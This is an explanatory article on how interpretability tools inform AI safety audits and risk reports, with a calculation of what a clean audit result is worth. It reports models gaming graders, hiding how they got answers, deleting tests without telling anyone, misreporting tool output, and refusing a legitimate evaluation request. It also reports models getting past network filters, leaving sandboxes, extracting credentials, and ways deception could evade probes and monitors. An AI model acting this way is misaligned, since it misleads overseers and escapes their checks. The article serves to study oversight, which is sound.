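The results don't imply that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown more active, though they acknowledge that such a search could miss them. When steering caused misconduct, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims. Recognising a test might simply prompt the model to apply its principles. That would be more reassuring than deliberate pretence, but the model would still look safer in the test than it is.

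### Claude Opus 4.6 and attribution graphs

The February 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used attribution graphs to investigate specific mistakes. One was the case described earlier, in which the model reported 491 although its tool had returned 492. The researchers had suspected a lie because of features related to bugs and deception.

In the graph described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, one path ran from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. A stronger path ran from an "ends in 91" feature that became active while the model read the question, before it used the tool. The model therefore seems to have written 491 because it had already worked out that answer. The deception features were active only after it wrote the number.

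The graph shows where the number came from, but it doesn't fully excuse the model. The model seems to have recognised afterwards that its report was misleading, because when the researchers had it write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Even so, it didn't correct the false account it had given the user of what the tool returned.

Another graph helped explain a failure during training, in which the model repeatedly calculated that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then wrote 48. The training data wrongly gave the answer as 48, so training had rewarded the model for saying it. The researchers traced the output to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. This supports the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and that this memory was competing with its calculation.

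Sometimes the internal evidence supported the model's own explanation. Opus 4.6 refused to help disguise safety tests so that other models wouldn't recognise them, saying that this would undermine safety evaluations. The request was legitimate and meant to improve such evaluations, so the researchers wondered whether the explanation was an excuse. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message before the model began its reply, and no new features for concealment became active when it gave its reason. The model seems to have mistaken the request for a harmful one.

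The researchers repeated the steering experiment with four directions for evaluation awareness. As controls, they used differences between unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. They tested both sets in automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model puts the new model through invented scenarios and grades its behaviour. Only one direction, the contrast between being tested and having a conversation, led to a moderate increase in misconduct. The model steered this way scored worse than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from the company deploying the model.

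Other results hardly changed. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero, as did scores for flattery and for helping to deceive users. Accuracy on biology questions didn't rise, so the researchers found no sign that the model had been hiding knowledge on those tests.

The direction contrasting fiction with reality was among the most effective in the audits of Sonnet 4.5, but it had a much smaller effect on Opus 4.6. The two experiments used different auditing set-ups, but the difference in results suggests that evaluation awareness isn't a single direction that researchers can identify once and reuse.

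Apollo Research also tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no serious misconduct. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided it could learn little without much more work, and gave no formal assessment.

### Claude Mythos Preview and actions it represented as wrong

Anthropic first scanned training transcripts on a large scale during its work on Mythos Preview. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that showed how its task would be graded. In another, features for security bypass and stealthy investigation were active while the model found a way to run commands without the tools it was meant to use.

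A third case shows why people have to read the flagged transcripts. The model needed to delete some files but had no tool to delete them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. The researchers worried more about training on this behavior than about the behavior itself, because rewarding a model for doing something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions.

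The most serious cases came from early versions of the model. In one, the model was told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but its overly broad search displayed the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it exposed the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once it saw the answer. The model then submitted the leaked number without saying how it had found it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

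The model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader of the transcript could have caught the cover-up without any internal tools. The internal evidence was more useful for showing that the search itself was probably innocent. Anthropic saw no cover-ups of this kind in the final version.

#### Features that can encourage or prevent an action

Anthropic found that strengthening a feature for a forbidden action often made the model less likely to take it. In the main example, the model lacked the credentials it needed to submit a code change, so it searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while it did this.

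Weakening this feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach and tried ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, and further strengthening led to refusals.

The researchers propose that such features represent both an action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, the feature mainly evokes the action at low strength, but the sense that it is wrong dominates at high strength. As evidence, they report that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the closest. The highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the connection is weak.

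If the explanation is right, an auditor who sees an active feature related to misconduct can't tell whether the model is about to break a rule or stop itself. Removing all of these features could also make a model less cautious.

#### Calm and recklessness

The researchers then studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They took real transcripts from inside the company, cut them off just before the action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to do damage. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

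Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than at similar points where the model stopped to think. This matches the steering result, which makes it more likely that the directions matter in normal use. An auditor who searched only for hostile or deceptive features would have missed these directions.

Interpretability tools were less helpful in explaining how training had changed the model's behavior. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common. The researchers couldn't attribute these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. In some cases, they found the cause without interpretability, by searching the training data for key phrases.

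#### Tests and graders

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) just before each of the model's turns in the behavioural audits. They excluded scenarios that openly mentioned a test.

| Setting | Turns with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Behavioural audits | 7.6% (another 9.4% were ambiguous) |
| Ordinary coding work inside Anthropic | about 0.3% (7 of about 2,700) |

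In most of the 7.6%, the model didn't mention a test. The contrast with ordinary work suggests that the measure isn't just producing random false alarms. But the stakes were also much higher in the audits than in the coding work, and the researchers acknowledge that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes situations. Results from a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with those from the NLA.

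Steering an early version to weaken its evaluation awareness again made the model more willing to help with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

Some transcripts also suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work. In one, the instructions prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and added a variable with no function, No_macro_used, set to "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a checker, although the model hadn't mentioned a checker in its writing. The variable is suspicious by itself, so the description is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether thoughts about a grader had caused the model to add it.

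In another transcript, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't report the deletion. The NLA's explanations mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens. SAE features for rule-breaking were also active, but none for graders were. The researchers trust the NLA here and suspect that their SAE was too small to include such a feature. The instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so it would be unsurprising if the model represented grading in some way.

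### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: unstated awareness of grading

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes much wider monitoring than before. For most of post-training, researchers ran probes on every transcript rather than a sample. A Claude model with access to an NLA then investigated the worrying transcripts and looked for places where the activations didn't match the stated reasoning.

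In one case, the model had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA described this as a way around the filter. In another case, the model copied from a finished solution it had found in a project's history, then presented the result as ordinary work in its final report. A probe for boredom flagged this transcript, which shows that a useful probe can have a misleading label.

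The NLA's descriptions also suggested motives for stopping work early. The model's instructions were to search exhaustively, but after one search it told a user that no relevant papers existed. The descriptions referred to running out of tokens, yet the model had 2.43 million left. If the descriptions are accurate, a mistaken belief about its token budget would explain why it stopped. Because the investigator was looking for mismatches, these cases don't show how common mismatches are.

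The researchers measured awareness of grading more systematically in coding tasks. They sampled tokens for the NLA as in the earlier counts of evaluation awareness, and had Claude judge the descriptions. Most of the awareness they found was passive, meaning the model represented the existence of a grader but didn't seem to act on it. In other transcripts, the model seemed to choose its actions to please the grader.

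This second kind occurred almost only in tasks that the researchers had classed as having a high risk that the model would exploit its grader. Probes supported the NLA's results. Awareness of grading increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use.

Steering against grader awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The researchers concluded that the awareness mainly affected superficial communication habits, and they found no reason to think it had seriously harmed the model's alignment. However, they ran the experiments on a different version of the model and warned that results for the final version could differ significantly.

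### Claude Opus 5 and the November 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), outputs from both more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

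An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audits, and another model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) quotes the system card's finding that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

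These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of single turns. A transcript contains many turns, and more than half of Mythos Preview's full audit transcripts also contained some sign of awareness.

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism, because a model that recognises a test as it refuses a harmful request might have refused anyway.

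Another test gives a rough idea of how much awareness could explain. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded how often models used files or credentials from outside it.

| Model | Audit transcripts with awareness linked to a choice | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
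| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score but very different rates of breaking out of the sandbox, so awareness probably doesn't explain most of that difference. The comparison is loose because the awareness scores and breakout rates come from different tests, and a model could recognise the sandbox as a test more often than it recognises the audit scenarios.

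### Rhyme and theory-of-mind circuits

These audits share only their methods with the research on circuits for rhyming and theory of mind, and none of their findings relies on such a circuit. The system card for Opus 4.6 does include the couplet about the carrot, but only as an example of output from the tool that describes activations.

A theory-of-mind circuit could help an auditor check whether Mythos Preview, when it added its No_macro_used variable, represented what a grader would believe after reading that variable. The researchers didn't trace how any such representation formed, or change it to see whether the model still added the variable. The patching experiments on Bob's beer and Carla's coffee would be hard to repeat on a long coding session.

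### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published research on the internals of its own models, but its best-known study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), examined models that its researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow subjects and found that it began to misbehave in unrelated ones. They used an SAE to compare the model before and after this training, much as Anthropic did with versions of Sonnet 4.5.

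One of the features that had become more active, called "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misconduct, and weakening it in the spoiled models reduced misconduct. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. The experiments that strengthened and weakened the feature provide stronger causal evidence than most of the system cards contain, but the researchers knew which training had caused the problem.

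A later OpenAI post, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), estimates which features contributed to individual bad responses, because the features that change most during training aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour.

Google DeepMind's published work has concentrated on probes for detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and proposes designs that handle long inputs better. The research informed probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini to detect signs that a user is seeking help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Anthropic's audits mostly look for misconduct by the model itself, which is harder to label and therefore harder to train a probe to detect.

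## How much weight can a release decision put on this evidence?

Finding no fault in a search of a model's internals is a reason to think a hidden fault is less likely, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic uses such searches as evidence in its published risk reports, but doesn't claim it can clear a model by studying its internals alone.

### Internal evidence in a written safety argument

Anthropic's system cards describe individual models at release, while its risk reports argue for an overall level of risk, given both the models and the safeguards around them. In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), internal evidence matters most for sabotage, in which a model working inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely.

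The argument separates two kinds of fault. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it across a wide range of ordinary work and hide it when necessary. A model with context-dependent misalignment would act on a harmful goal only in a narrow set of situations, and might behave well in all others. Anthropic makes three claims to show that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't have the first kind:

1. Models trained in the company's usual way are unlikely to develop such a goal.
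2. The assessment before release found no sign of one.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide one from such an assessment.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone. Interpretability mainly supports the second and third, alongside simulated scenarios, outside testing and monitoring of early use. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended search of the model's internals. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this search would have caught a harmful goal that was active in many contexts, but didn't expect it to catch one that was inactive in the contexts studied.

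The third claim also relies on the model being bad at deception. Opus 4.6 still got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, and Anthropic reasoned that such an unreliable model would give itself away somewhere. This argument weakens as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to complete secret side tasks undetected while writing out long reasoning, though it succeeded only about 3.8% of the time. Tests of ability are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August risk report on Model 2, a model Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

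Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which makes the same case for Opus 4.6 alone, explains why it matters so much whether the model has coherent goals. A model without them is very unlikely to be systematically resisting researchers, who can therefore trust their other tests more. But a model that was resisting could also distort the tests meant to show that it has no such goals. Internal evidence could help, because a model may have less control over its activations than over its words.

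The April update lists six routes to serious harm, including planting security holes in code and copying the model to an outside server. Anthropic rated its evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt them as moderate for five routes and weak for the sixth, in which the model runs an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's systems. The evidence for the sixth was weak partly because a model might do this just to get round a limit on a task. Anthropic rated none of the listed safeguards above moderate. These ratings combine several kinds of evidence, so they don't show how much the internal searches added.

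Because models can recognise tests, Anthropic relied mainly on records of real use inside the company. It also used steering to make the model less aware of being tested, but had no direct evidence that this would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when tested. Anthropic didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

The update also describes an audit of a model that researchers had trained to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, even though the model hadn't been trained to conceal it, apparently because the audit never reproduced those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour, which is a good argument for continuing to monitor models that pass an audit.

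The decision to use a model inside Anthropic comes before release and is also risky. All six routes involve internal use, and the company admits that it didn't know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the August report, the blogger thezvi describes a new check before internal use. The check is much shorter than the later review, and most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. A search that takes several person-weeks would be hard to fit into it.

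### What the risk ratings mean

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic kept the "very low" rating in February and April 2026, although it considered Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card that listed the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. In August, the company raised its rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

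According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records, so the rating rose because of behaviour that the company had overlooked and that internal searches had not revealed.

The labels don't correspond to stated probabilities. Anthropic thought its August arguments probably still supported "very low", but thezvi would be inclined to say "medium". Without numbers, a reader can't tell how far apart these judgements are, or how much a clean internal search should change either one.

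### What a clean result is worth

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that a search finds half of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound models.

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 50/905, or about 5.5%. An alarm raises it to 50/95, or about 53%. Nearly half of alarms would be false, so a developer would need to investigate an alarm before cancelling a release over it.

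If $p$ is the share of models with a fault, $s$ the share of faults the search finds and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Nobody knows any of these three numbers for real models. Measuring $p$ would require a method that finds every fault. Researchers have measured $s$ only on planted faults, where it varies widely with the fault and the tool. Measuring $f$ requires models that are known to be sound, and the largest comparison of auditing tools included none. In the sabotage exercise described earlier, the auditors correctly cleared both harmless models, but a process that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both one time in four.

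The answer depends heavily on these unknowns. A clean result would leave a 9.5% chance of a fault if the search found only 10% of faults, and a 1.2% chance if it found 90%. If only 1% of models were faulty, about nine in ten alarms from the original search would be false.

A single value for $s$ can also be misleading. Suppose half of the faulty models have a goal that is active almost everywhere, and the other half have one that is active only in rare situations. If the search finds 90% of the widespread faults and 10% of the rare ones, it still finds half of all faults. After a clean result, the chance of a widespread fault falls from 5% to about 0.6%, but the chance of a rare one stays at about 5%. Anthropic likewise expected its search to catch broad goals and miss narrow ones.

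A second search helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If the two searches fail independently, two clean results lower the chance of a fault to about 3%. If the second misses exactly the same faults and raises the same false alarms, the chance stays at 5.5%. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but as thezvi points out, the August report accepts that many of its claims would fail if the model could act covertly.

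### Training against an internal signal

If a developer finds a deception feature and penalises the model whenever that feature is active, training might stop the feature from signalling deception without stopping the deception.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, and later layers produce a deceptive answer if either is large. The activation is (1, 0) when the model deceives, and a probe measures the first number. The model receives a reward of 1 for deceiving a grader and a penalty of 2 for setting off the probe.

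| What the model learns | Activation | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To deceive as before | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| To deceive using the second number | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty might work as intended, because honesty scores better than detectable deception. But undetectable deception scores best, so training will favour it if it arises. The probe would then read zero on a model that was still deceptive. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because undetectable deception never incurs it.

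An experiment in the April update shows how much feedback can weaken a detector. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite training transcripts in which a monitor had reliably detected cheating, to make them look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to count it as a severe problem. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the kinds fell below that threshold. This monitor reads text, so the figures don't carry over to probes, but training against a probe would also give a model repeated feedback.

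Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning. The April update reports no exceptions for activations and two for reasoning. The first is that some training data from earlier models had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. The second, more serious exception is a technical error that gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written in February that it didn't train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look any particular way. A policy against such training is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks that the training code follows it.

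The same problem can also arise more slowly, even if nobody trains on the monitor's output. When the monitor detects a fault, developers change the training to fix it, so the monitor still influences the next model. Suppose one attempted fix in five removes a fault, one in ten only hides it from the monitor, and the rest do nothing. A developer who keeps trying until the monitor no longer detects the fault will end up with a hidden fault one time in three.

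Anthropic tries to limit this by looking for the root cause and by separating three sets of data. A monitor or audit finds the problem, a separate simple test shows whether a fix works, and the training data for the fix comes from a third source. This is sensible, but the test can still mislead if it misses the same problems as the monitor. thezvi argues that using monitoring results as anything other than an alarm for catastrophes will encourage models to hide their reasoning. That standard would be hard to meet, since a developer can hardly ignore the faults it finds.

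### The dispute over reliability

In April 2025, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set out Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The next month, Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability was unlikely to be that reliable for very capable systems. Imperfect tools leave part of a model unexplained, so a failure to find deception can't show that there is none. Nanda didn't think behavioural testing would be reliable enough either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

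The two positions are closer than they look, because a method could detect most problems and still miss a deceptive model, particularly one that deceives only in rare situations. They differ mainly on whether a search that finds no problems could ever justify high confidence.

Anthropic's later documents set a more modest standard than the 2027 goal. In February 2026, the company wrote that it didn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. The August report lists alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" among the safeguards Anthropic wants in place before AI can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic could meet that condition without reliable detection. The target date hasn't passed, but these reports don't suggest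 that Anthropic is close to the goal.

Nanda has since moved further in the same direction, with the turn to concrete safety tasks at Google DeepMind described earlier. If a tool is judged by how much it helps with such tasks, it can be worth using even if it could never show that a model is safe to release.

Critics also question what developers infer from the internal evidence they have. In its summary of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic states that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. Active features related to rule-breaking show that the model represents the action as forbidden. The word "aware" suggests that the model also understands this and goes ahead anyway. Šekrst and Geld's objection to NLAs applies here, since a model could represent the rule in its instructions without drawing any conclusion about its own conduct. The difference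 affects the remedy, because clearer instructions might help a model that failed to apply the rule to itself but would do little for one that knowingly disregarded it.

Anthropic and thezvi also disagree about how much evaluation awareness undermines Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic holds that it does so only partly, while thezvi thinks it could undermine them a lot, and more so if the model is dangerous. In the terms of the calculation, $s$ would then be lowest for the faults that matter most. thezvi does accept that evidence from NLAs gives some reassurance. thezvi was at first sceptical about publishing risk reports but no longer is, because they disclose problems that Anthropic could have kept quiet. However, thezvi found the August arguments weaker than expected and became slightly less confident that the risk is low.

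### Who may look inside

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence without access to a model's weights or activations. Until late 2026, the published arrangements mostly let them test a model's behaviour or read the developer's account of it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. Anthropic let METR read all the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were justified (Anthropic, 2025). METR could therefore assess the whole argument, but reading the report did not enable it to repeat the experiments. A METR staff member later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system for Mythos Preview. The best attack almost always got past the monitor. The staff member found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

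OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that it had API access to the model, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. None of these would have let METR train a probe or steer the model.

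Both companies announced closer arrangements in late 2026, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Programming interface, written reasoning and questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
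| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

If METR's employee-like access extends to the interpretability tools, its staff could repeat a steering experiment or apply an NLA to transcripts that Anthropic didn't select. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in tools for examining models' internals, so some of their work at OpenAI will probably involve activations, but how much depends on the agreed scope.

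Outside teams with this kind of access could also estimate some of the missing numbers in the calculation. They could plant faults in some copies of a current model, leave other copies unchanged, and ask the developer's auditors to identify the altered ones without telling them how many there are. This would measure detection and false-alarm rates on a model as capable as the one awaiting release, though still only for planted faults.
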